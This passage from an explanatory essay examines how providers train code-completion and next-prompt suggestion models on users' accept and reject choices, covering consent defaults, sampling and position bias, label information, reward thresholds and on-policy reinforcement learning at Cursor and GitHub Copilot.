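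Critics object mainly to how providers obtain consent. In its record of OpenAI's privacy policy, ConductAtlas notes that an opt-out system enrols most users without their agreement. Anthropic's announcement presents its setting as a choice, with a summary that uses the words "opt in", while ConductAtlas describes training on conversations as the default. Users can make mistakes even when asked directly at sign-up. Martisiute, in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, explains that new Cursor users choose whether to turn on Privacy Mode, and admits to having allowed training by accident.

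In the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest" rather than consent. This legal basis lets a company process personal data for its own purposes unless the person's rights outweigh them. Users can object. On this view, GitHub doesn't need to treat a toggle the user hasn't changed as consent.

The objection to defaults is stronger for suggestions than for chat in one respect. Most people know that a company can read what they type into its assistant, but fewer would guess that pressing Tab, or not pressing it, might produce a training label. Users can't decide whether to accept a use that the provider hasn't described. Providers could easily fix this with a sentence in the settings menu.

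### Whose choices remain

Permission rules determine whose records end up in the training data. GitHub excludes Copilot's business customers. It also excludes students and teachers who get the Pro plan free, as heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports. Employers and universities exclude other users. Washington State University doesn't let people use personal Copilot plans on its code unless they have disabled AI training and obtained written approval, according to its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*.

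This matters because the people who drop out work differently from those who stay. Take the suggestion "open a pull request", which asks the assistant to submit a change for colleagues to review. In an invented population of 1,000 users, each of whom sees the suggestion once, 600 have business accounts and the other 400 have individual ones:

| Group | Users | Acceptances | Accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
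| Business accounts | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Individuals who opted out | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Individuals who did not | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |

The provider is allowed to train only on the third group's records, so its training log shows a 5% accept rate for a suggestion that 28% of all users want. A suggester trained on that log would learn to avoid the suggestion. It would then be used for everyone, including the 600 business users who liked the suggestion most.

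Weighting the rows can fix only part of the problem. If the provider knew that a quarter of individual users had opted out, it could give more weight to remaining users who resembled them, perhaps people working on large private projects. But it has no rows from business accounts to weight, and hobbyists may be a poor substitute. If the terms allow it, telemetry that counts accepted suggestions from business accounts would reveal the gap between 40% and 5%, but the model couldn't learn from those counts what to write instead.

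The default setting also affects whose data is collected. JetBrains turns detailed data sharing on by default only for its non-commercial licence, which is for individuals. Its data will therefore lean towards hobby projects, along with work from any paying customers who opt in. The setting applies to each machine separately, so a non-commercial user who opts out on a laptop must opt out again on a new desktop. Until then, JetBrains may receive the work done on the desktop.

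Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also distort the sample in another way. If opted-out users contribute only the conversations they rate, the provider mostly gets conversations in which an answer was good or bad enough to prompt a rating. Their ordinary turns, where they accept a suggestion like "run the tests" or type over it without thinking, stay out of the training data.

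## What an accepted or rejected suggestion measures

A user accepts a suggestion only if three things are true. The user has noticed it. The user is willing to send it, because it matches what they meant to say or replaces it with something they like well enough. And accepting it is easier than typing. The chance of an acceptance is therefore a product:

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \Pr(\text{noticed}) \times \Pr(\text{willing} \mid \text{noticed}) \times \Pr(\text{easier} \mid \text{noticed, willing})$$

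Suppose "add a test for leap years" is an excellent suggestion that 90% of the people who notice it are willing to send, but it appears under a long answer, where only 40% notice it. "Run the tests" is a mediocre suggestion under a short answer, where 80% notice it and half of those are willing to send it. If 80% of the willing users in both cases find accepting easier than typing, the excellent suggestion has an accept rate of 29% and the mediocre one 32%. A suggester trained on these choices would learn to prefer the mediocre one.

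### Unread suggestions

Phone keyboards, which suggest words in a strip above the keys, give some idea of how often suggestions go unread. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) reports that, on average in eye-tracking data, people looked at the strip and picked a word for 18% of the words they typed, looked but picked nothing for 38%, and never looked for the other 44%. If a log recorded only picks, 82 of every 100 words would therefore look like rejections, and for more than half of those the person hadn't seen the suggestions.

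The share is probably lower for grey text in an empty input box, since the text stays in place and the user is about to type there. It won't be zero, because fast typists largely ignore word suggestions and programmers tend to type fast.

When several suggestions appear in a list, the chance of noticing one depends on its place. Position bias is the tendency to pick an item because of its position. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, measured it on ten million recommendations of related articles, some of which they shuffled at random. In one of the two services they studied, users clicked the top item 0.189% of the time, about one and a half times the 0.123% expected if position had made no difference.

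The usual model of this, the examination hypothesis, splits a click into two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{click on item } i \text{ in place } k) = e_k \times r_i$$

Here $e_k$ is the chance that the user examines place $k$, and $r_i$ is the chance that a user who examines item $i$ wants it. Suppose three suggested prompts are equally good, with $r = 10\%$ each. If users examine the first place 90% of the time, the second 70% and the third 50%, the click rates are 9%, 7% and 5%. Someone who compared only the click rates would conclude that the first prompt was nearly twice as good as the third.

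Click rates by position don't measure $e_k$ alone, because a good system puts its best items first. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) adds that position bias can differ between search queries. A cleaner test compares cases where the same two neighbouring items have swapped places. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) does this for the clickable answers that a search engine offers when it asks what the user meant, a format much like a row of suggested prompts. The bias was much weaker between positions low in the list than between those near the top.

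ByteDance's training pairs consist of clicked and ignored suggestions, but a user who ignored the third prompt may not have read it. This problem can be worse with the eight instructions that Min and colleagues describe for creative writing. Developers can correct for position if they can estimate how often users read the suggestion in each position.

### Good enough to send

Users don't necessarily ask themselves whether a suggestion is what they wanted to say. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked people to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, a language model instructed to favour one side offered to continue the text. Afterwards, 19 of the writers watched a replay of their session and explained each choice.

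Most writers accepted suggestions they broadly agreed with. One said that some of the suggestions they accepted "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another accepted a few while learning how the feature worked and how to delete the inserted text. Both writers' acceptances are recorded as 1, even though the second writer disagreed with the model's whole stance. Rejections were no easier to interpret. One writer called a suggestion "fine" but rejected it because they preferred to make the point in their own words. Another deliberately typed fast to keep suggestions from interrupting.

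A suggestion can also change what the user wants. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People began thinking of something to say, then switched to judging the finished sentence that appeared. Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions of an earlier experiment, which included a control group without AI. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even apart from the text that writers had accepted.

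Some of that link must come from people's writing influencing the suggestions, since the model was continuing what they had already started to write. People are also more likely to drift from what they intended when writing an essay about social media than when fixing a bug. A programmer who has just watched an edit break the build knows what to ask for next. But the next step in a coding session is often less clear. Someone who was about to read through the changes sees "run the tests", thinks that sounds sensible, and presses Tab. The log records a correct prediction, even though the suggestion changed what the user did. Over months, such suggestions could also change users' habits.

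### The effort of accepting

Users sometimes don't accept a suggestion even when it is right. Li and Feit note that phone users do this with word suggestions, and that selecting a suggestion can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. Selecting one saves time only if enough of the word is left to type.

On a computer, pressing Tab is quick, and most of the time spent on a suggestion goes to reading it. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, estimated that each four-word phrase after the first added 610 milliseconds to the time people needed to choose one. Choosing from a row of three therefore takes about 1.2 seconds longer than choosing a single suggestion. Someone who types five characters a second can write "commit" in that time, so it is reasonable for them to ignore the row even if it contains the right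 command.

Longer suggestions save more typing. "Add a test for empty dates" would take the same typist about five seconds to type. But a longer suggestion is also more likely to contain a wrong word, and correcting it uses up some of the time saved. The email writers in the 2021 study edited 21.3% of the suggestions they accepted.

People also differ in how much they like suggestions, regardless of the time saved. Li and Feit trained a simulated typist by reinforcement learning. When rewarded only for speed and accuracy, it accepted suggestions for 7% of words. With an added reward for accepting correct suggestions, it did so for 19%, close to the 18% for human typists. This suggests that people accept a good share of suggestions for reasons other than efficiency, perhaps out of habit or because they dislike spelling long words. The 7% may be too low, though, because without the extra reward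 the simulated typist sometimes failed to learn that suggestions could save time.

### How much one bit can carry

Information theory puts a limit on what a developer can learn from each choice. If users accept a share $p$ of suggestions, a single accept-or-reject label carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This quantity, the entropy, reaches its maximum of one bit when acceptances and rejections are equally common. At a 30% accept rate it is 0.88 bits, and at 10% it is 0.47.

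The average combines two very different values. At a 10% accept rate, an acceptance carries $\log_2(1/0.1) = 3.3$ bits and a rejection only 0.15, because rejections are much more likely. A thousand rows contain about 100 acceptances, which provide roughly 70% of the information. The rest comes from 900 rejections, many of which may be suggestions that nobody read.

The label can carry at most 0.47 bits of information, including information about who the user was, how rushed they were and where the suggestion appeared on the screen. The suggester can learn only from the part that concerns the suggestion's text.

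### The person, the moment and the suggestion

One way to estimate the size of that part is to predict the user's choice without looking at the suggestion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*. They obtained about 66,000 code completions logged over six months from 113 developers at a large technology company. They trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% and tested it on the rest.

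Before each suggestion appears, the network uses 12 numbers to predict whether the developer will accept it. None of these numbers describes the suggestion itself. Seven describe the developer's previous week, including the share of suggestions they accepted and the average time between suggestions. Four describe the project in the same way, and the last is the version of the code editor.

The network's accuracy was 97.3% on the original test data and 92.2% on a version with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. The 97.3% is less impressive than it looks because, judging from the reported error rates, developers accepted only about 9.5% of the suggestions in the original data. A program that always answered "reject" would therefore be right about 90.5% of the time. The same program would score 50% on the balanced data, so 92.2% is a strong result.

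At a 9.5% accept rate, each label carries 0.45 bits of information. A rough calculation from the error rates suggests that about 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain once the network's prediction is known. So about two-thirds of the information in these labels was available before the developer read the suggestion.

Two features did most of the work. Without the developer's past accept ratio, accuracy on the unbalanced data fell to 90.8%, and without the editor version it fell to 89.9%, about as good as always answering "reject". (The weakened network still found most of the acceptances, but raised many more false alarms.)

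The quality of the suggestions may still affect whether developers accept them. A developer who writes routine code may have a high accept ratio because the model is good at routine code, so the ratio partly measures the quality of that person's suggestions. The editor version is also ambiguous. The company confirmed that newer editors tended to come with newer models, and developers accepted more in the older versions. It explains that the model, trained on older code, became outdated as software libraries changed. If so, the editor version partly reflects how good the model's suggestions were in general. But a change in how a new version displayed suggestions or logged acceptances could produce the same pattern.

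Jiang and colleagues tested some properties of individual suggestions, including their length and similarity to the code before them. None of these crude measures separated accepted suggestions from rejected ones by a useful margin. Whether the code fits what the developer is trying to do matters most, but as Jiang and colleagues point out, nobody can observe that when the suggestion appears.

The result comes from code completions at a single company, so the two-thirds won't carry over exactly to next-prompt suggestions. The general pattern probably will, so the same label can warrant very different weight depending on the user. An acceptance from someone who accepts 2% of suggestions carries 5.6 bits of information, compared with 1.3 bits from someone who accepts 40%, so it is much better evidence that the suggestion was good, unless the user hit Tab by accident.

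### The message the user types instead

The message a user types after rejecting a suggestion, such as "undo that, you changed the wrong function", carries far more information than the rejection. If it was one of 1,000 equally likely messages, it carries about 10 bits, over 20 times as much as the average accept-or-reject label at a 10% accept rate. Some of that information reflects only how the user phrased the message.

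Typed messages often contain detailed criticism. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort the user messages from a set of conversations into three groups. GPT-5 classed 30.5% as follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example". Another 33.1% referred back to the conversation without such feedback, and 36.4% were new requests.

A reply also provides a training target at every word. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to predict the user's reply to its drafts while also raising a single score for the whole conversation. To keep the denser signal from replies from dominating training, the researchers capped its effect on the model's weights at half that of the score. Learning to predict replies reduced the number of messages the user had to send by 8% on coding tasks and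 17% on writing tasks. However, the user was another language model, and real people's replies are less orderly.

Typed messages are also an imperfect record of what users would write on their own. When a user accepts a suggestion, the log doesn't include what they would have typed instead. A developer who trains only on messages that followed rejections is therefore training the suggester only on requests it got wrong. The user may also have read the rejected suggestion before typing, in which case it could have influenced the message. The best sample comes from turns in which no suggestion appeared.

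Users also leave some of their reactions out of their messages. The participants in *ThoughtTrace* wrote private notes about their reactions while they chatted. These notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but the messages from the same conversations contained only 450. A user who finds an answer too long may move on to the next question without saying so.

### How predictable the next message is

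A developer learns little about the suggester from a rejection if no suggester could have guessed the message. Three studies from 2026 measure how predictable the next message is, and their results depend heavily on which messages they test.

Chen and colleagues test only the easier cases. For the largest public part of their benchmark, they started with 3.2 million ChatGPT conversations and kept 148,000 after removing other languages, duplicates and noise. A language model then judged whether each conversation's final message followed from what came before. It rejected about 80%, for reasons such as the user changing the topic or bringing in private information. A stronger model checked the rest. The researchers also kept some rejected conversations by cutting them back to an earlier, more predictable point. This left about 18,300 examples.

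OnePred keeps a short running summary of what the user seems to want and makes three guesses at the next message. Three judge models grade each guess from 1 to 5 against the real message, and only the best guess counts. A grade $s$ becomes a score of $(s-1)/4 \times 100$. The table gives the results on the public ChatGPT conversations.

| Grade | Meaning | Score | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
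| 5 | Same request, equivalent wording | 100 | 16% | 14% |
| 4 | Same request, different wording | 75 | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | Same topic, different question | 50 | 25% | 23% |
| 2 | Same general area | 25 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | Unrelated | 0 | 15% | 21% |

The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro with OnePred's running summary, averaged 47.9 across the three parts of the benchmark. That is a grade of 2.9, just short of "same topic, different question". Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 44.0 after training, or a grade of 2.8. But few individual guesses were close to the average. On the public conversations, Gemini guessed the right request 38% of the time and was far off almost as often.

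The smaller model scored 37.0 before training and improved without any clicks. Nearly all of its reward came from judges comparing its best guess with the message the user sent. Chen and colleagues chose this over training the model to copy the message, because copying would penalize a correct guess worded differently. The same judges also graded the final test, so the model might have learned to match their particular preferences. That doesn't seem to have happened, since human graders gave it 45.0.

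*ThoughtTrace* reports much lower figures. Its 1,058 participants each used one of 20 models for everyday tasks of their own choosing. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then each made one guess at the user's next message. These three models averaged 21.6 from the conversation alone, on a scale where 25 means "minimal overlap". The average rose to 30.6 when they were also given the user's private notes on what they were thinking, so the guesses were still mostly wrong. The researchers tested only turns with informative notes. Those are presumably the turns where the conversation leaves most unsaid, so 21.6 is probably too low for ordinary messages.

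The third study, Kikuta's *Edit Recommendation* (2026), is the closest to a working product. It covers requests to change something the assistant has just produced, such as a program or an email, and doesn't screen them for predictability. A judge model breaks each real request into separate requirements, and a guess counts as a match only if it meets all of them. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, matched 28% of 1,136 requests with one guess and 47% with five. Guessing the same five stock requests every time, starting with "Make it shorter and more concise", matched 17%.

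Users' next requests were hard to guess mainly when they contained new information. For example, after the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session, one user wanted to add that the session could be held at the team's regular Monday meeting, which the conversation had not mentioned. gpt-6.1-sol's five guesses succeeded 18% of the time on requests with new information and 57% of the time on the others. Judging by the averages, about a quarter of the requests contained new information. The success rate also fell with length, from 64% for requests of up to 30 characters to 26% for those over 70.

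A second model can partly predict which suggestions will fail. When Kikuta used one to withhold unpromising suggestions, gpt-6.1-sol's success rate on the remaining ones rose from 47% to 62%. But suggestions appeared 72% less often, and users would have lost 63% of the correct ones.

Kikuta didn't show the suggestions to users, so these are rates of correct prediction, not accept rates. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a single grey suggestion is right 28% of the time and users notice it 56% of the time, as often as phone users look at word suggestions. Correct predictions can then produce an accept rate of at most about 16%, even if users accept every correct suggestion they notice. If a provider with those numbers reported a 30% accept rate, nearly half of the acceptances would come from people sending something other than what they had meant to ask.

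## Setting the reward and training on live choices

To train on users' choices, a developer must first assign each one a numerical reward. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain Cursor's method with a simple scheme that gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

These numbers come from a threshold, $\tau$, which here is 0.25. An acceptance earns $1-\tau$ and a rejection earns $-\tau$. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

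$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$$

Showing no suggestion earns 0, so the policy with the highest average reward shows a suggestion only when $p$ is above $\tau$. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15.

The penalty for rejections makes silence worthwhile. If a developer gave a reward of 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, showing a suggestion could never score worse than showing nothing, so the policy would learn to make one on every turn.

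### Choosing the threshold

At $\tau = 0.25$, three rejections cancel out one acceptance. A developer can derive the threshold from the time a suggestion takes to read and the time it saves. Suppose reading a suggestion takes 1.5 seconds and accepting it saves 6 seconds of typing. The user spends the reading time whether or not they accept, so showing a suggestion with acceptance probability $p$ saves $6p - 1.5$ seconds on average, which is positive when $p$ is above $1.5/6 = 0.25$. The display rule $p > c/(b+c)$ gives the same threshold, because an acceptance saves a net $b = 4.5$ seconds and a rejection loses $c = 1.5$ seconds.

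*Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) builds a reward this way for a tool that completes words. It starts from estimates that a person takes 40 milliseconds to read a character, 60 to move their eyes to the suggestion and back, and 521 to write a character. A ten-character suggestion is then worth showing if it has about a 9% chance of being accepted, and a two-character one if it has about a 13% chance.

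To measure how much suggestions slow typing, the researchers then had nine people type 42 sentences on a keyboard with and without suggestions, and compared how long each person took to press the same key in the same place. A correct suggestion slowed people by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, whatever its length. When the simulation used roughly these delays, the best threshold fell to zero, so the tool should always have shown its top guess.

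People don't like suggestions that are always on, though, and Chitnis and colleagues conclude that users care about more than speed. The simulation also kept the estimate of 521 milliseconds per character, which was for a device that reads handwriting from muscle signals. Most people type faster than that, so suggestions save them less time. A threshold based only on time will probably be too low, and the developer has to raise it to account for annoyance, which is harder to measure.

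A single threshold also ignores length. At five characters a second, "run the tests" saves 2.6 seconds of typing. If it takes 1.5 seconds to read, its threshold should be 58%, not 25%. Windsurf, another code editor, makes a related objection to accept rate as a measure. It prefers to measure the total amount of code its Tab model helps people write, which also depends on how much code each suggestion contains. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and make further suggestions, but Cursor hasn't published the formula.

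### One update by hand

The policy's average reward in a situation $x$ is the sum, over everything it might output, of each output's probability times its reward $R$. The developer wants to know which way to move the weights $\theta$ to raise this average. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the answer is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

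This is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a developer can estimate it without knowing why users press Tab. The developer lets the policy make suggestions, records the rewards and averages the products.

Take a policy with one weight, $\theta$, which shows a fixed suggestion with probability $s = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise shows nothing. It starts at $\theta = 0$, so $s = 0.5$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-s = 0.5$ for showing and $-s = -0.5$ for silence. With $\tau = 0.25$ and $p = 0.4$, there are three possible outcomes:

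| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and accepted | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Shown and rejected | 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Not shown | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The average product is $0.2 \times 0.375 - 0.3 \times 0.125 = +0.0375$, so the update raises $\theta$ and the policy shows the suggestion more often. If $p$ were 0.1, the probabilities of the first two rows would be 0.05 and 0.45, and the average would be −0.0375. With a step size of 1, one update moves the chance of showing the suggestion from 50% to 50.9% in the first case and to 49.1% in the second.

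In general the gradient is $s(1-s)(p-\tau)$, which is very small when the policy rarely shows a suggestion. At $s = 0.01$ and $p = 0.4$ it is about 0.0015, a twenty-fifth of its value at $s = 0.5$. A policy that has wrongly learned to show almost no suggestions therefore recovers slowly. Developers can prevent this by always showing a small share of suggestions at random.

A real suggester also chooses the words in each suggestion. The log-probability of a suggestion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and in the simple version of the method every token gets the same reward. If a user rejects "push to main" because they wanted another branch, the update makes both "push" and "main" less likely.

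### Noise and baselines

The reward from a single choice is a poor estimate of $p - \tau$. At $p = 0.4$ the reward averages 0.15, but each reward is either 0.75 or −0.25, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} = 0.49$. Averaging over 100 displays cuts the standard error to about 0.05, which is enough to tell that the suggestion is worth showing. But to separate a suggestion that 42% of users accept from one that 40% accept, a developer would need about 4,800 displays of each, and the difference would still be only twice its standard error.

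One remedy is to subtract a baseline from every reward, which removes much of the noise if the baseline is good. As Lambert explains, this leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on what the policy did. In the one-weight example, the policy shows a suggestion and stays silent equally often, so a constant baseline is multiplied by +0.5 as often as by −0.5 and cancels out.

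The user's average past reward would make a good baseline here, since Jiang and colleagues could predict most acceptances from past behaviour and the editor version. Suppose one user accepts 60% of suggestions and another accepts 5%. Their average rewards are 0.35 and −0.20, so without a baseline, training mostly reinforces whatever the first user sees and suppresses whatever the second sees. After subtracting each user's average, the first user's acceptances count for 0.40 and rejections for −0.60, while the second user's rejections count for only −0.05 and their rare acceptances for 0.95, the largest weight of the four.

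The developer must also subtract the baseline from the reward for silent turns. Silence then scores −0.35 for the first user and +0.20 for the second, so the policy correctly learns to make more suggestions to the first user and fewer to the second. The developer can't do this with a log that contains only displayed suggestions.

### Why the data must be fresh

The gradient formula averages over what the current policy does. After an update, the choices already in the log come from an older policy, and treating them as current can move the weights in the wrong direction.

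Suppose a policy always makes one of two suggestions. Users accept "run the tests" 40% of the time and "commit this" 30% of the time, so with $\tau = 0.25$ the average rewards are 0.15 and 0.05. The policy starts by making each suggestion half the time, and after some training it suggests "run the tests" 90% of the time. With fresh data, the gradient towards "run the tests" is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0.15 - 0.05) = +0.009$, and training continues in the right direction. With the old half-and-half data, it is

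$$0.5 \times 0.15 \times 0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 = -0.015$$

Training on the old data pushes the policy back towards the worse suggestion, "Commit this", because that suggestion also has a positive reward and appears five times as often in the old data as it would in fresh data. Developers can correct for the difference, within limits, by reweighting the old data, or they can collect new data after each update.

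### Cursor Tab

Cursor collects new data for each update of its Tab model, which runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The company releases a new version, records which suggestions people accept, and uses the results for the next update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day when Cursor published its account in September 2025. At 400 million, each cycle covers 25 to 33 million requests, but not all of them produce training data, because the model doesn't make a suggestion every time and Cursor can't train on data from users in Privacy Mode.

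The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, total acceptances rose by about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), so users accepted about as many suggestions with fewer interruptions.

Cursor doesn't give the accept rate itself. If it was 30% for the old model, users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. The new model would make 79 suggestions instead of 100, with about 30 accepted and 49 rejected. Under the simple reward with $\tau = 0.25$, the total would rise from 5 to about 10.6. So the reward can double while the number of accepted suggestions stays about the same.

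Removing 21% of suggestions at random would have removed 21% of acceptances, but the total held steady. The new model must either have dropped almost only suggestions that users would have rejected, or have written better ones to make up for the acceptances it lost. We can't tell from the published figures which it did. Cursor also doesn't describe the comparison behind the figures or give margins of error, so the 1% difference could easily be zero.

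*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor found the method effective enough to apply a similar one to its coding agent.

### A separate filter

A developer can also leave the suggester unchanged and train a second, smaller model to decide when to show its suggestions. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot worked this way. It used a logistic regression to compute a score from 11 features, including the programming language, the last characters before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's team guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, but doesn't know what GitHub trained the model to predict.

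GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* attributes a 6% relative rise in the accept rate to a later version of this filter, which used more of the programmer's context and habits. It doesn't report how many suggestions the filter hid that users would have accepted, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were better off.

Filters can also perform poorly. The company that supplied the data for Jiang and colleagues already used a filter called Circuit Breaker. Its accuracy, calculated from the reported improvements, was about 57% on the original data and 38% on the balanced data, where random guessing would score 50%. A 32-billion-parameter language model, asked directly whether the developer would accept, scored about 86% and 49%. The small network with 12 inputs beat both easily. The test may be unfair to Circuit Breaker, though, if the log contained only suggestions that it had already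 let through.

A filter takes little compute to train and can't damage the suggester. It can also learn from older choices more safely than a policy gradient can, because it predicts what users do with a suggestion, and that changes more slowly than what the suggester writes. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself, because that model already represents the code in far more detail than 11 features can, and because Cursor wanted it to stop producing bad suggestions in the first place.

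### Fresh data without users

GitHub has since used a different source of reward, a large reasoning model that acts as a judge. It did this for Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which predict a programmer's next change anywhere near the cursor. According to *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025), GitHub first trained the model on finished code changes from its own projects. That model was too cautious and often suggested nothing, partly because finished changes don't show the intermediate steps. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, trained the model to imitate them, and improved it by reinforcement learning with the judge.

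GitHub reports changes in how often each release showed suggestions and how often users accepted them. The last column below multiplies the two, again assuming equal opportunities.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Implied acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
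| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's May release looks much like Cursor's, though GitHub doesn't report using live choices as the reward for any of its releases. Cursor's figures therefore don't prove that a developer needs live choices to get this kind of result. The table can't show which method is better, because the products and starting points differ.

In the newest account of Copilot, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the current model writes eight responses to each recorded editing situation. A response gets a reward of 1 if a language model judges it acceptable and automatic checks don't reject it as malformed, and 0 otherwise. The baseline comes from the eight rewards for the same situation. If it is their average and five responses pass, the baseline is 0.625, and subtracting it leaves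 +0.375 for each pass and −0.625 for each failure.

This is also on-policy training, since the responses come from the model being trained. It needs fresh outputs, but users don't have to grade them. A judge can grade eight outputs for the same situation, while a user sees only one.

Users' choices still matter because the judge has to agree with them. Gong and colleagues ran the judge on recorded situations where users had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion. An AI agent then studied the judge's mistakes and rewrote the judge's instructions, and this process was repeated for 24 rounds. The revised judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer good suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer bad ones. These gains are modest, and they were measured on the same examples the agent had studied.

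The judge gives any edit a 0 when the recorded answer is to make no edit. When the recorded answer is an edit, silence needs a mark of only 0.5 out of 1 to pass, while an edit needs 0.8. Gong and colleagues found that being lenient towards silence in doubtful cases produced models that did better with real users. The lower pass mark serves the same purpose as Cursor's −0.25.

GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each response against others for the same request, does not work when a developer has only one response per request. RLinf's open reproduction of Cursor's method instead uses a version of PPO without the extra model that normally supplies PPO's baseline. PPO compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to the same output, and stops rewarding further change once their ratio has moved too far from 1. RLinf relies on this limit to keep training stable despite noisier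 updates.

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way raised its score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on 1,000 Python completions. A 32-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 6.5. DeepSeek-V3.1, not programmers, assigned the scores, so the experiment shows only that the training loop works and that a small model can learn to score well with a particular judge.

### When nobody has read the suggestion

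Under Cursor's scheme, an unread suggestion counts as a rejection. Suppose users who read a suggestion accept it 40% of the time, but half of users never notice it. The logged accept rate is then 20%. With $\tau = 0.25$, the average reward is $0.20 - 0.25 = -0.05$, and the policy learns not to make the suggestion.

That is a mistake, because showing the suggestion saves an average of 0.45 seconds per display. Using the earlier figures, each person who reads it gains $0.4 \times 6 - 1.5 = 0.9$ seconds on average, and people who don't notice it lose nothing. The mistake also persists, because a policy that shows no suggestions collects no choices that could correct it.

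If the program can identify unread suggestions, for example because the user began typing at once, the developer can give them a reward of 0. The average reward becomes $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$, and the policy shows the suggestion. If the program can't identify them but the developer knows that a share $e$ of suggestions are read, the threshold for the logged accept rate should be $e\tau$, or 12.5% in this example. The rewards would then be 0.875 for an accepted suggestion and −0.125 for any other.

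This correction needs the right $e$ for each situation. If 80% of users notice a suggestion under a short answer and 40% notice one under a long answer, the thresholds should be 20% and 10%. With the same threshold for both, the policy will show too many suggestions after short answers or too few after long ones. Time-outs worsen the problem because they count slow readers as rejecting the suggestion.

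Ignored suggestions need a penalty, but a smaller one than suggestions the user explicitly dismisses. Gong and colleagues count the two separately, and in the version of Copilot they released, users dismissed only 1.74% of the suggestions that appeared as grey text. If only dismissals were penalized, the policy could show almost anything and still earn a positive total reward.

### From code edits to messages

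The documentation for Claude Code and Qwen Code doesn't describe training of this kind. A provider trying it would first run short of data. Tab makes a prediction at every keystroke, while a next-prompt suggestion appears at most once per turn. A service with 100,000 daily users who each take 20 turns has two million opportunities a day, half a percent of Tab's requests, and would need about two weeks to collect as many as Cursor gets in one cycle. The provider could update on smaller, noisier batches, or wait and train on partly outdated choices.

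The decision is simpler for next-prompt suggestions than for code completion because there is no next keystroke to wait for, so each turn can be a separate decision with its own reward. A code editor can hold back and make a better suggestion after the next keystroke. If the user has typed "th" and might want "this" or "they", one more letter settles it. Chitnis and colleagues studied when waiting helps and found that, in a test with 500 likely words, looking ahead changed the best decision in only about 2% of situations, even with the penalties that most favoured waiting.

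The suggester must be able to suggest nothing. If it is instructed to write one likely message, it will always write one, and reinforcement learning can't reward a silence that never occurs. Gong and colleagues addressed this before reinforcement learning, by training the model to imitate examples in which the right answer was no edit 45% of the time. A suggester of messages would need similar examples, such as turns after which the user sent a message that nobody could have predicted.

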